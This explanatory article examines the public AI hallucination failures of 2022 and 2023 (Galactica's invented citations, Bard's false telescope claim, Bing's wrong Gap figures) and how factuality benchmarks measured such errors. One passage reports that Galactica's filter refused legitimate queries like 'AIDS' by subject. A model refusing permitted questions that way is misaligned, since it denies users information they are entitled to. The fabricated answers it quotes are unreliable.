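# The public hallucination failures of 2022 and 2023 and their effect on how AI factuality is measured

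## What a hallucination is and how it was measured before November 2022

In AI research, a hallucination is content that a model generates and presents as fact although it is false or unsupported. Until late 2022, mostly computer scientists used the word in this sense. Then, over about seven months, several AI systems made such errors publicly. Meta withdrew Galactica, a demonstration system for scientific writing, within days of its release. Google advertised its chatbot Bard with a wrong answer about a telescope, and lawyers in New York cited court cases in a filing that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had invented. Researchers had already been counting hallucinations for years, mostly in a setting quite unlike a chat. That earlier work is the baseline for judging whether the public failures changed how factual errors are measured.

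### Why fluent text can be false

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it gives high probability to each next token, which is a word or part of one. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It does not look anything up unless the developers add retrieval, which fetches documents when the question is asked so that the model can base its answer on them. The model reproduces grammar and tone almost perfectly because they recur across millions of training sentences, but it is less likely to get an obscure person's birthday right because that may appear only once.

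Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They explain such errors by using the model as a classifier that judges whether statements are valid. The classifier is given a set of statements, half true and half random errors, and labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. The model's rate of generating errors is then, roughly, at least twice the classifier's error rate. The classifier does well on spelling because it follows a pattern, but birthdays have no pattern, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. In the simplest case, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model trained on that text should get at least 20% of birthdays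 wrong before any further training, even if the text contains no mistakes.

That bound covers only the first stage of training, and it does not apply to a model that always answers "I don't know". Developers then train the model further, often to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues think that errors survive this second stage because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for abstention (declining to answer or admitting not to know), so guessing can only raise a model's score. This argument about incentives does not measure how much of a particular chatbot's error comes from test scoring. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists this explanation and two others: a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input, and the tendency of human raters, whose judgments shape the later training, to prefer answers that agree with them.

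### Faithfulness and factuality

Before ChatGPT, most researchers used a definition of hallucination that came from work on summaries and translations. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines it as text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". The source is the input given to the model, such as an article to summarize or a table to put into words.

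Faithfulness is agreement between a generated text and a source text that the model was given. Factuality is agreement between a generated text and the world, whether or not there was a source. Ji and colleagues adopted this distinction, but others did not. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021) used "factuality" in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* to mean agreement with the input documents, which is faithfulness. So an older paper with "factuality" in its title may not measure agreement with the world.

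Most of the public failures were open-world factual errors, which are false statements a model makes when answering without any source text. Because there is no source text, checking these statements requires outside evidence.

### The quarrel over the word

"Hallucination" entered computer vision around 2000 as a positive term for adding plausible detail to a blurry image. Researchers in captioning, translation and summarization later applied it to mistakes in generated text. Ji and colleagues defended this use, arguing that such text, like a psychological hallucination, is hard to tell from the real thing at first glance.

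Psychiatrists objected to the term "hallucination". According to *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024), Østergaard and a colleague argued in a schizophrenia journal that an AI system has no senses, so it cannot perceive something that is not there, and that its errors come from data and prompts. They also argued that the metaphor adds to the stigma patients already carry by linking a software fault to a symptom of mental illness. *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) proposed "confabulation" as a more accurate metaphor. *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024) explains that this is the medical term for producing false memories without meaning to deceive. Emsley, the editor of the journal *Schizophrenia*, tried the chatbot on a study plan of his own and wrote in *ChatGPT* (2023) that he preferred "fabrications and falsifications".

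The alternatives to the term "hallucination" have problems too. "Confabulation" is also a psychiatric term, as Maleki and colleagues point out, and *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* limits the comparison to outward behaviour because a language model has no memories of its own life to get wrong. "Fabrication" usually implies intent. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses "confabulation" more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant on one run and a closely related but incorrect one on the next.

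This disagreement matters when comparing studies, because two reported hallucination rates may count different things. Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases for papers from 2013 to October 2023, found 333 that defined the term, and concluded that no consistent definition exists. They also found hardly any definitions outside computer science before ChatGPT came out, which links the spread of the term to ChatGPT's release rather than to any one public mistake.

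### The same sentence, checked twice

A BBC news article shows the difference between checking against a source and checking against the world. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, gave it to several summarizing systems. It describes how Zac Goldsmith, a British member of parliament, won the Conservative party's vote to become its candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary began: "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". (UKIP, the UK Independence Party, was a rival party.)

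A checker who has the article can show in a minute that this is wrong. The article gives the man's name as Zac, says he was the favourite for the Tory nomination, and mentions UKIP only because he hoped to win over some of its supporters. It also says Boris Johnson is still mayor and will step down the following year. The checker doesn't need to know who eventually won, or anything else about British politics. A program that compares two texts can attempt the same check.

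If someone asks a chatbot who the new mayor of London is, without supplying an article, and gets the same sentence back, the checker has nothing to compare it with. The checker has to find out who was mayor on the day of the question, who led UKIP, and whether there is a politician called Nigel Goldsmith. Official records settle who was mayor. No document will record that Nigel Goldsmith does not exist, so the checker has to search, find nothing, and decide when to stop looking. Checking is easy for the mayor of a capital city, but it takes real work for a little-known academic's career or a court decision that may be in a database the checker has not opened.

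The two checks can also give different results. Another system's summary dated the election to 2016, a year the article never mentions, so the date is unfaithful to the article even though it is correct.

Maynez and colleagues ran both checks. They took 500 articles, each with summaries from four systems and a one-sentence summary by a BBC journalist, and three annotators marked every stretch of text that the article did not support. Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained unsupported text, as did 77% of the journalists' summaries, because journalists add things they happen to know. On this check alone, the journalists did no better than the systems. For the second check, the annotators could also use Wikipedia and Google Search, and they found that more than 90% of even the best system's hallucinations were wrong. The researchers presumed the journalists' summaries to be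 true and did not put them through the second check.

### Most measurement compared a text with its source

Nearly all the methods that Ji and colleagues catalogued in 2022 resemble that first, quick check. The simplest count the words that the output and source share. Others extract small facts from both texts and look for a mismatch, such as a birth year of 1961 against 1963. Some use one program to write questions from the output and another to answer them from the source, on the assumption that the answers should match if the output is faithful. Still others use natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one passage entails another, to score how far the source entails the output.

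Many researchers had good reasons to use the source as their only reference. The tasks of the day came with one, and Ji and colleagues note that listing every acceptable output for an input is too expensive and almost impossible. They described the study of hallucination in question answering, where answers are compared with general knowledge, as still at an early stage and without a standard definition. Trivia benchmarks did test models against facts about the world, though usually with multiple-choice or one-phrase answers, and some developers ran their own factual tests.

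Tools built to check a text against its source were also poor at measuring whether it was true. Maynez and colleagues compared automatic scores with their annotators' judgments using a rank correlation, on which 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The entailment score, the best they tried, had a correlation of 0.43 with judgments of faithfulness and only 0.26 with judgments of factuality. For ROUGE-1, a standard word-overlap score, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.13.

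### TruthfulQA, the main exception

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built a test with no source text. It has 817 questions, with a median length of nine words, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. They wrote every question so that some people would get it wrong. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, gave a true but uninformative answer about mirrors being glass, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

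TruthfulQA tests for what Lin and colleagues call imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that a model has learned to treat as likely because people often write them. A bigger model learns its training text better, so they made the unusual prediction that it should repeat popular errors more. The largest model in one family was indeed 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When they changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, bigger models did better again, so odd phrasing is unlikely to explain the result.

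They scored the test in two ways:

- **Free answers.** The model writes a full sentence, and a human judges whether it is truthful and whether it is informative. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" passes, and a model that said only that would be perfectly truthful. Hence the second mark. As a cheaper substitute the authors trained a version of GPT-3, which they named GPT-judge, to predict the human verdict on truth, and it agreed 90–96% of the time.
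- **Multiple choice.** The model writes nothing. The authors compute how probable it finds each of a set of true and false reference answers, and the score is the share of that probability which falls on the true ones. No model did significantly better than random guessing.

When models wrote their own answers, the best one, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of questions, against 94% for a human. The human figure comes from one participant, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. GPT-3's low score is partly a result of how the questions were selected. For 437 of the 817 questions, TruthfulQA tested candidates on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right.

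Not every scheme treats abstention as truthful. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) classifies "I don't know" as not factual, though not hallucinated either, so the same reply can count for a model in one scheme and against it in another.

TruthfulQA does little to measure invented citations or false biographies, mainly because they are a different sort of error. A popular misconception appears often in the training text, and a model will tend to repeat it in the same form. A court case that never happened doesn't appear there, so, much as with Kalai's birthday, the model fills the gap with something plausible, and perhaps with something else on the next attempt. Lin and colleagues expected larger models to make fewer errors from learning the training text badly but to produce more imitative falsehoods, so a model's rank on TruthfulQA need not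 match its rank on invented references.

The test's format is also a limitation. Each short question gets one verdict, whereas a biography may contain thirty separate claims, and no one has written a list of true and false answers for it in advance. GPT-judge does not solve this, since it was trained on answers to the test's own questions. Lin and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits, writing that the test leaves out long texts, extended chats and highly specific topics, and that a good score would not show a model to be truthful in a specialized field. To measure invented references, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* had to start instead with 84 documents generated by two ChatGPT models and the 636 works those documents cited.

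### The public episodes, November 2022 to June 2023

- **15–17 November 2022:** Meta releases Galactica and withdraws the public demo two days later.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **February 2023:** Google's advertisement for Bard contains a false statement about a space telescope.
- **February 2023:** Microsoft demonstrates its new Bing chatbot, and the presenter misses several errors in its answers.
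- **April 2023:** The press reports that ChatGPT accused an American law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that does not exist.
- **April 2023:** An Australian mayor says that he may sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's false claim that he went to prison for bribery.
- **May 2023:** The cases that ChatGPT invented for a lawsuit in New York become national news.
- **June 2023:** Mark Walters, an American radio host, sues OpenAI for defamation over an invented embezzlement claim.
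- **22 June 2023:** The judge in the New York case fines the lawyers.

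## Meta's Galactica demo, November 2022

Meta AI released Galactica, a language model for science, on 15 November 2022. Visitors to a public website could request an encyclopedia article, lecture notes or a literature review. Scientists began posting its mistakes on Twitter within hours, and Meta took the website down on 17 November. CNET's *Meta Trained an AI on 48M Science Papers* (2022) reports that the demo lasted two days, while *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022) gives three. The developers published a long paper alongside the demo, so their measurements from before the release can be compared with the problems the public encountered.

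### What Meta trained and what it promised

*Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes five models, the largest with 120 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Taylor and colleagues trained them on 106 billion tokens of text, 83% of which came from 48 million scientific papers. According to the paper's breakdown, about 40 million of those papers were included only as abstracts because their full texts were not openly available. The rest of the text was mostly computer code, Wikipedia and other reference works, and databases of chemicals and proteins. Taylor and colleagues wanted to test whether a smaller, carefully chosen body of text would work as well as the huge, unsorted web scrapes other developers were using.

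The Galactica team's larger aim was to replace the search engine. A search engine points scientists to documents, while a language model might store what the documents contain, combine it and write it up. The team expected this to be the next way people would access scientific knowledge. They had already used Galactica on their own paper, to suggest missing citations and to help write the abstract and conclusion.

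Meta was less guarded in its publicity, advertising that Galactica could summarize academic literature, solve maths problems and generate Wiki articles. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted on launch day that a user could type a text and Galactica would generate "a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the tweet in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can't handle criticism* (2022).

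Meta disclosed Galactica's central defect from the first day. According to Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense*, the website told users that the model could "hallucinate", that its text might look authentic and highly confident and still be wrong, and that they should verify it. AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science* also records a warning on the outputs themselves. Meta's website also invited people to have their articles written for them.

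### Two days online

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, tried Galactica on subjects he knew. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible* reports that it produced citations with the names of real authors that led to research papers and code repositories that don't exist. AI Business names two of those authors, Alldieck and Pumarola. Black wrote that in every case the answer was wrong or biased "but sounded right and authoritative".

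Galactica also gave CNET's reporter lecture notes on bone biology that would have made him fail his degree, and suggested that one plus two is not three. When two researchers writing in The Conversation asked it to explain technical concepts from their own fields, it used the right buzzwords but got the details wrong, for example by mixing up related algorithms. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, said 85% of Galactica's Wikipedia-style article about him was incorrect.

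Some users tried to make Galactica fail. AI Weirdness asked for a citation for the first proven demonstration of room-temperature fusion, which has never happened. Galactica supplied one, dated 1939, with a history of the laser that doesn't exist. Others got it to write up a study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. These prompts contain a false premise, so they are weak evidence of how Galactica would treat a sincere question, but they show that it would supply a reference for an event that never happened.

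Galactica refused queries such as "racism", "AIDS" and "queer theory". Computing's *Meta pulls Galactica language model three days after launch* reports that a message told the user the query had failed the content filters. The filter blocked queries by subject, regardless of whether the model could answer them accurately, so it blocked a legitimate question about AIDS and let the one about fusion through.

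Meta disabled the demo early on Thursday 17 November, but the models remained available to researchers. Papers with Code, the Meta-affiliated site that had helped to build Galactica, thanked people for their feedback and announced, without giving a reason, that it had "paused the demo for now". Computing attributed the decision to the false information, but LeCun told CNET that the team had been "so distraught by the vitriol on Twitter". He also tweeted that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it".

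### What the paper had tested

The paper's headline results mostly compare Galactica with other models. On a test of 434 well-known equations, it wrote 68.2% correctly, against 49.0% for a recent version of GPT-3. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, its best score was 20.4%, against 8.8% for PaLM, a much larger Google model. Both results are real advances, but a visitor who has read that Galactica can "solve math problems" cares whether the answer is right, and on MATH it was wrong about four times in five.

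The only test aimed at falsehoods was TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions. On its multiple-choice version, the 120-billion-parameter model scored 26%, while OPT and BLOOM, two larger open models, scored 21% and 19%. Taylor and colleagues reported that Galactica beat the others but that its absolute performance was still low. They reasonably inferred that bad data alone could not explain why language models do poorly on the test, since their own training text was carefully chosen. The score was therefore a warning that clean scientific text had not made the model truthful. The test did not measure how often Galactica would invent a paper, because it did not ask the model to write one.

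The citation tests came closer to that. Galactica generates references token by token, like the rest of its text, rather than looking them up. In the training text, Taylor and colleagues put a pair of markers around each citation, which consisted of the paper's title and an author's surname. When a passage calls for a citation, the model writes the opening marker, then a title and a surname. If the right title appeared only once in the training text, the model may produce one that merely sounds like a title in that field, which is probably how it came to credit Alldieck and Pumarola with papers they didn't write.

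Taylor and colleagues tested this in three ways and compared the largest model with search tools that they had built for the purpose:

| Task | Items | Galactica names the right paper | Best search tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the paper that introduced a machine-learning method or dataset | 644 | 51.9% | 30.9% |
| The same for concepts from other sciences | 110 | 69.1% | 17.3% |
| Supply the missing reference at a given point in a real paper | 1,869 | 36.6% | 8.2% |

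"Galactica: A Large Language Model for Science" calls the comparison with search an important result, but the comparison leaves out a difference in how the two methods fail. The search tools chose from an index of actual references, so even their wrong results were real papers. Galactica could name a paper that did not exist, and the accuracy figures count both mistakes equally.

The last row of the table is closest to what a scientist would want from such a tool. A 36.6% match rate over 1,869 contexts is about 684 matches and 1,185 misses. Some of the misses may not be errors, since more than one paper can suit the same sentence. Others must be real papers that were the wrong choice, and some are presumably invented. Taylor and colleagues don't report how many were invented.

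An appendix to "Galactica: A Large Language Model for Science" sorts answers into correct, incorrect and hallucinated, but only for a smaller model with 6.7 billion parameters. It compares two ways of writing citations, by title and by an alphanumeric code. For machine-learning methods whose paper was mentioned once in the data, the title version was correct 13.8% of the time and hallucinated 54.5% of the time. For papers with 500 or more mentions, it was correct 78.6% of the time and never hallucinated. Hallucinations thus made up about 63% of the misses for the most obscure papers and none for the most famous, a range too wide to estimate how many of the larger model's 1,185 misses were hallucinated. The pattern fits Kalai and colleagues' later argument that language models tend to hallucinate facts, such as people's birthdays, that appear only once in their training data.

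The same appendix reports that with codes, the model hallucinated only 3.5% of the references to methods mentioned once, but it named the right paper just 1.8% of the time and the wrong one in nearly every other case. Taylor and colleagues chose titles because they were more accurate overall, and wrote that titles carried a greater risk of hallucination, particularly in smaller models. The choice was reasonable on the measure they were using, but it meant that a failed citation would now look like a plausible paper.

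Galactica's developers also did not score any long answer for truth. The appendix includes a Wikipedia-style article, a literature survey and a set of lecture notes that Galactica wrote, but does not comment on their accuracy. The closest the developers came to grading free prose was a test in which the model described a protein's function, which they scored by word overlap with a reference description. Maynez and colleagues had found that measures of this kind were almost unrelated to factuality in news summaries. The public asked mainly for the kinds of text that the developers had displayed but not scored.

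### The dispute

Black objected to more than Galactica's mistakes. He argued that its text would slip into real submissions, where it would be hard to detect, and that researchers would be credited with papers they never wrote, in citations that other authors would then copy. He thought a warning on the website could not prevent this, because people would use the text elsewhere without the warning. The two-day demo was too short to test his forecast, but his point about the warning holds whether or not the forecast was right.

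Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington who studies how information spreads, called Galactica a "random bullshit generator" and complained that Meta had promoted it as a source of facts when it worked more like an autocomplete game. Chirag Shah, who studies search at the same university, told MIT Technology Review that such systems look magical in demonstrations but cannot, in principle, work in the way their promoters claim. He expected the big companies to keep releasing them "because they can" and because each feared that another would do it first. In March 2022, he and the linguist Emily Bender had argued that a search system should help people explore and make sense of information, not just match or generate an answer.

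LeCun replied that Galactica was a demo, not a finished product. He compared it to a driving assistant in a car, a convenience that does not relieve the driver of the need to think. He wrote that good papers would still contain new science, and that some of their authors would have used Galactica to help write them. A Meta spokesperson told CNET that it was a research experiment and "not a source of truth". The paper *Galactica* partly supports this defence. Taylor and colleagues wrote that a model which stores knowledge in its parameters may blend facts together, which they called hallucination. They expected such models to need retrieval for fine-grained facts, and called it critical to have a way of verifying outputs before anyone used language models in production.

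That passage also counts against Meta, whose researchers had named the missing part before the company released the system to the public without it. LeCun later defended Galactica by comparing it to a driving assistant, but his launch-day tweet had promised that it would do the whole job. His defence is stronger against the charge that the approach was hopeless. Citation accuracy rose with every increase in model size, and the smaller test model invented far fewer references to well-known papers than to obscure ones, although it still invented 6.1% of references for the most-mentioned datasets. Shah's "in principle" is too strong for that evidence. But scientists rarely need help finding papers that everyone cites, and the smaller model invented the most references when the papers were little known.

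Some people took a middle position. According to Silicon Republic, machine-learning engineer Enric Domingo at first found Galactica "a very interesting tool" for exploring new topics, but began to doubt its references after more testing. A letter in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*, supported the researchers, regretted the abuse they had received, and attributed part of the reaction to distrust of Meta. The Decoder pointed out that scientists might turn to general-purpose models instead, which could be even less accurate.

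Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who had created the MATH benchmark, told CNET that developers should probe a model for this kind of hazard before releasing it, and that Meta's AI division, unlike DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, had no safety team. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought Meta should have done serious user studies first. Both wanted a record of what happens when people use the system for its advertised purpose, which none of the benchmarks in *Galactica* provided.

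### What Meta said a year later

In November 2023 Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that Galactica had never been meant as a product and that its release had been low-key. But the gap between what people expected and where the research stood "was too big", she said, and Meta had "probably misjudged" those expectations. She said the company had withdrawn Galactica to make sure it did not mislead people. This explanation is closer to the critics' account than to LeCun's remark about vitriol, though the two can both be true, since the complaints and the abuse arrived together.

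Pineau also said that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because it was trained on scientific text. The published evidence for this is thin. Galactica scored five and seven percentage points higher than the two other open models on TruthfulQA, but the *Galactica* paper doesn't compare how often models make things up when they write at length.

The practical lessons she drew were about the release. Meta had released Galactica without a guide to responsible use, which it had since learned to provide, and she said that if she were doing it again she would "manage the release". Meta released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023, and researchers had to fill in a form to get it. When someone asked LeCun why, he answered that the last time Meta made a model available to everyone, people said it would "destroy the fabric of society". Within about a week, someone leaked Llama's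 files online.

### What one withdrawal can show

The examples from those two days show that Galactica made certain kinds of error and that specialists could find them within hours. They don't show how often it made them, because nobody published the number of requests and people are more likely to post an answer that mentions an imaginary book than a correct one. Marcus's 85% is the closest thing to a measurement. Factual precision is the share of an answer's separate claims that outside evidence supports, and his figure is a rough estimate of the remaining share. But it covers only one article, and Marcus, who was the article's subject, judged it himself.

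Galactica's withdrawal is also weak evidence about the rest of the industry. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, acknowledged the same weakness, and left it online. The outcomes may have differed more because of who released each system and what they had promised than because of how often each was wrong.

At Meta, Pineau spoke of a usage guide and a more careful launch, and LeCun publicly defended requiring people to fill in a form for access to Llama. Neither mentioned a new test for false statements in open-ended answers. Any evidence that Galactica changed what Meta measures would have to come from the reports on Meta's later models.

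## Errors in the Bard and Bing launch material, early 2023

ChatGPT had reached 100 million users by 1 February 2023, according to Quartz, and Google had made a rival chatbot an internal "code red" project. Google announced that chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine, developed with OpenAI, on 7 February, and Google held an event in Paris on 8 February. Both companies published sample answers to demonstrate their systems, and both sets contained false statements. The companies had chosen these examples themselves, whereas the questions put to Galactica had come from members of the public.

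### The telescope answer

Google launched Bard on Twitter with a short animation. The tweet, reproduced by Information Age, described Bard as "a launchpad for curiosity" that drew on information from the web. In the animation, a user asks which new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope they can tell their nine-year-old about. One of the three bullet points in Bard's reply, according to The Verge's *Google’s AI chatbot Bard makes factual error in first demo* (2023), is that Webb "took the very first pictures" of any planet beyond our solar system.

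Webb launched in 2021, but the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope in Chile captured the first image of an exoplanet, a planet outside our solar system, in 2004. Astronomers confirmed in 2005 that the object was a planet, according to Bove (2023), in *A robot's $100 billion error*, who cites NASA. Some journalists misreported Bard's claim, which was about pictures. Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, wrote that Bard had credited Webb with discovering the first exoplanet, and that the Chilean telescope had done so in 2004. But astronomers had been detecting exoplanets by other methods since the 1990s.

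The astrophysicist Grant Tremblay corrected Google on Twitter on 7 February and cited the 2004 paper behind the first image of an exoplanet. BGR's *Bard, Google's New AI Chatbot, Gave The Wrong Answer* reports that he also typed the question into ordinary Google Search, which returned the right answer. Bruce Macintosh, the director of the University of California Observatories, pointed out that he had imaged an exoplanet 14 years before Webb's launch. New Scientist and Reuters then covered the error. *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (Coulter and Bensinger, 2023) reports that Reuters ran its story on 8 February, shortly before the Paris event, when the advertisement already had more than a million views.

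Bard's launch material may have contained a second error. In *Can ChatGPT-like Generative Models Guarantee Factual Accuracy?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023) checked a video in which Bard tells a user when various constellations are visible, and found that Bard's dates for Orion did not match several sources. This is a weaker case because their own sources differ by a month and the right answer depends on the user's hemisphere.

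### Where the false claim may have come from

Five months earlier, NASA (2022) had published a post under the headline "NASA's Webb Takes Its First-Ever Direct Image of Distant World". NASA used "its" to mean that this was Webb's first such image. The post added that the Hubble Space Telescope had already imaged exoplanets directly, and that astronomers using the Very Large Telescope had discovered and photographed this planet in 2017. Newspapers were less precise. The headline *Nasa reveals first ever image of planet outside our solar system* (Kelvey, 2022) can easily be read as Bard's claim, although the article explains that Webb's images were not the first.

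Bard may have misread the NASA post or a headline like Kelvey's, but this is conjecture. Google did not explain the error in its public reply, and Bard's answer in the animation had no links to its sources. Bing usually gave links, which Zhao and colleagues considered an advantage.

The kind of test that could have caught the error depends on where the error came from. If Bard retrieved the NASA post and dropped the "its", the error was a failure of faithfulness, and a checker could have found it by comparing Bard's answer with the post. If Bard wrote the sentence from what it learned in training, it was an open-world factual error. It might also have been an imitative falsehood, the kind TruthfulQA tests for, if the training text contained enough careless headlines.

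TechCabal's *How to lose $100 billion in one day, the Bard way* (2023) argued that Bard might have been right, on the reading that its answer referred to Webb taking the first picture of one specific planet, LHS 475 b, which the European Space Agency had announced in January. TechCabal offered no evidence that Bard had drawn on that announcement. Webb also did not photograph LHS 475 b. Astronomers confirmed the planet from the dip in its star's light as it passed in front. Whichever planet the answer referred to, a parent who read it aloud would have told their child something false.

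### Google's reply

Jane Park, a Google spokesperson, told The Verge that the error showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process", which Google was starting that week with its Trusted Tester programme. She said Google would combine outside feedback with its own testing so that Bard's answers met "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness in real-world information". Groundedness is the degree to which known sources support a statement.

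Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced on the Monday that Bard would go to "trusted testers" before the general public. Tremblay's correction came the next day, so the mistake did not prompt the testing programme. Google's researchers had also already scored LaMDA, the language model behind Bard, on groundedness before ChatGPT existed.

John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, said the following Monday that Google had hesitated to announce a competitor to ChatGPT because of mistakes like this. According to Gordon, he said that no company wants to release a system that "either says wrong things or sometimes says toxic things". Employees complained that the company had rushed the announcement to get ahead of Microsoft's. Academics at Indiana University's Kelley School of Business suggested that an algorithm could go back to showing ordinary search results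 when its confidence in an answer falls below some threshold. This form of abstention depends on the confidence score being a good guide to accuracy.

### What the fall in Alphabet's shares can prove

The Bard error is famous largely because Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on Wednesday 8 February, and several headlines attributed the loss to one wrong sentence.

Reports differ on how far Alphabet's shares fell. Coulter and Bensinger give a drop of as much as 9% during trading, with nearly three times the usual volume. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s $100 Billion Stock Swoon Shows AI Stakes Are Rising* (2023) gives 7.7% for the day, while Quartz reports 9% at the close, apparently mistaking the day's low for the closing price. Bove put Alphabet's value the week before at $1.35 trillion. A 7.7% fall from there is about $104 billion and a 9% fall is more than $120 billion, so the widely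 reported $100 billion loss fits the closing price. The shares fell about another 4% on Thursday, and KSL's *How much money did Google lose after new Bard AI chatbot error?* puts the two-day loss at $160 billion.

In their opening sentence, Coulter and Bensinger blamed the fall in Alphabet's shares on both the false answer and a company event that "failed to dazzle". Google's executives had not explained how or when Bard would become part of search, whereas Microsoft had announced the day before that a version of the new Bing was already available to the public. CNBC's *Alphabet shares fall 7% following Google's A.I. event* (2023) explained the fall without mentioning the telescope. The shares slid during the presentation, and analysts at the investment bank Evercore thought the event's "little incremental news" might have contributed.

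Economists have a standard method for isolating the effect of news on a share price, called an event study. As *The Effects of Twitter Sentiment on Stock Price Returns* (2015) explains, the researcher picks an event and a window of days around it, then estimates how the share normally moves with the market, for instance over the previous 120 days. The share's actual return minus this normal return is the abnormal return. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (2026) writes it as

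AR = r − β × m

where r is the share's return that day, m is the return of the S&P 500 index, and β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the index. Suppose, for illustration, that the index fell 1% on the day Alphabet fell 7.7%, and that β was 1.1. The abnormal return would be −7.7% + 1.1%, or −6.6%.

This calculation removes the movement of the market as a whole, but the resulting figure still combines the effects of everything else that happened to Alphabet that day, including the Reuters story, the Paris event and any delayed reaction to Bing. Hourly prices would help only a little, because Reuters published just before the presentation began. The event date is also unclear, since Tremblay had posted his correction on Tuesday. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* calls its results descriptive, not causal, partly because news articles may report price moves that have already happened,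 as the headlines about a $100 billion mistake did.

Terada (2025), in *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?*, ran an event study of how OpenAI's product launches, investments and similar events affected Alphabet, Microsoft and three other large technology companies. Terada concluded that OpenAI's progress tended to complement these companies' businesses rather than directly threaten them, which suggests that an advance by OpenAI does not always cost Google money. Because the study covers OpenAI's news and not Google's errors, it does not establish what caused the fall in Alphabet's shares on 8 February.

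Investors clearly lowered their opinion of Alphabet that Wednesday. Bloomberg notes that its shares had fallen only 2.8% after its disappointing quarterly results, and a general slump in technology shares is an unlikely explanation because Microsoft rose about 3% the same day, according to Reuters. The error probably contributed, mainly as a sign of haste. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that Google had been scrambling to catch up on search, which led to a rushed announcement and an embarrassing wrong answer. But the fall doesn't show how much of the $100 billion loss was due to the error, and it is no evidence of how often Bard was wrong. Microsoft's shares rose 4.2% on the day of the Bing demonstration, which contained many more errors than Google's advertisement, but nobody had noticed them yet.

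### The errors in Microsoft's demonstration

Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, opened the third-quarter results of the clothing company Gap and asked Bing for the key takeaways. He then asked it to compare Gap with Lululemon in a table. "Look how amazing this is," he told the audience.

Dmitri Brereton, an independent search researcher, checked the Bing demonstration line by line and published his findings on dkb.blog on 13 February in *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023). He told CNBC that he noticed the errors only when he looked more closely to compare the two companies' launches (*Microsoft’s Bing AI made several factual errors in last week’s launch demo*, carried by South Western Times).

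Bing's summary of the Gap results started well, with the right sales figure. It then gave the unadjusted gross margin as the adjusted one, and an operating margin that appears nowhere in the document. It also had Gap expecting sales growth "in the low double digits", when the company had warned that fourth-quarter sales could fall by a mid-single-digit percentage. The comparison table was worse:

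| Figure | Bing's answer | Company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, operating margin | 5.9% | 4.6% (3.9% adjusted) |
| Gap, diluted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.77 ($0.71 adjusted) |
| Gap, cash | $1.4 billion | $679 million |
| Gap, inventory | $1.9 billion | $3.04 billion |
| Lululemon, gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Lululemon, operating margin | 20.7% | 19.0% (19.4% adjusted) |
| Lululemon, diluted earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 ($1.62 adjusted) |

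Zhao and colleagues checked the same table and counted six wrong figures out of twelve. They did not list Gap's inventory, which both Brereton and CNBC marked as wrong, so the total is seven.

Bing's errors about the Gap document were failures of faithfulness, because Bing was working from the document itself. Anyone could have found the mistakes within minutes by checking the same document. Even when a model has the source, it can replace a number in it with a more probable one.

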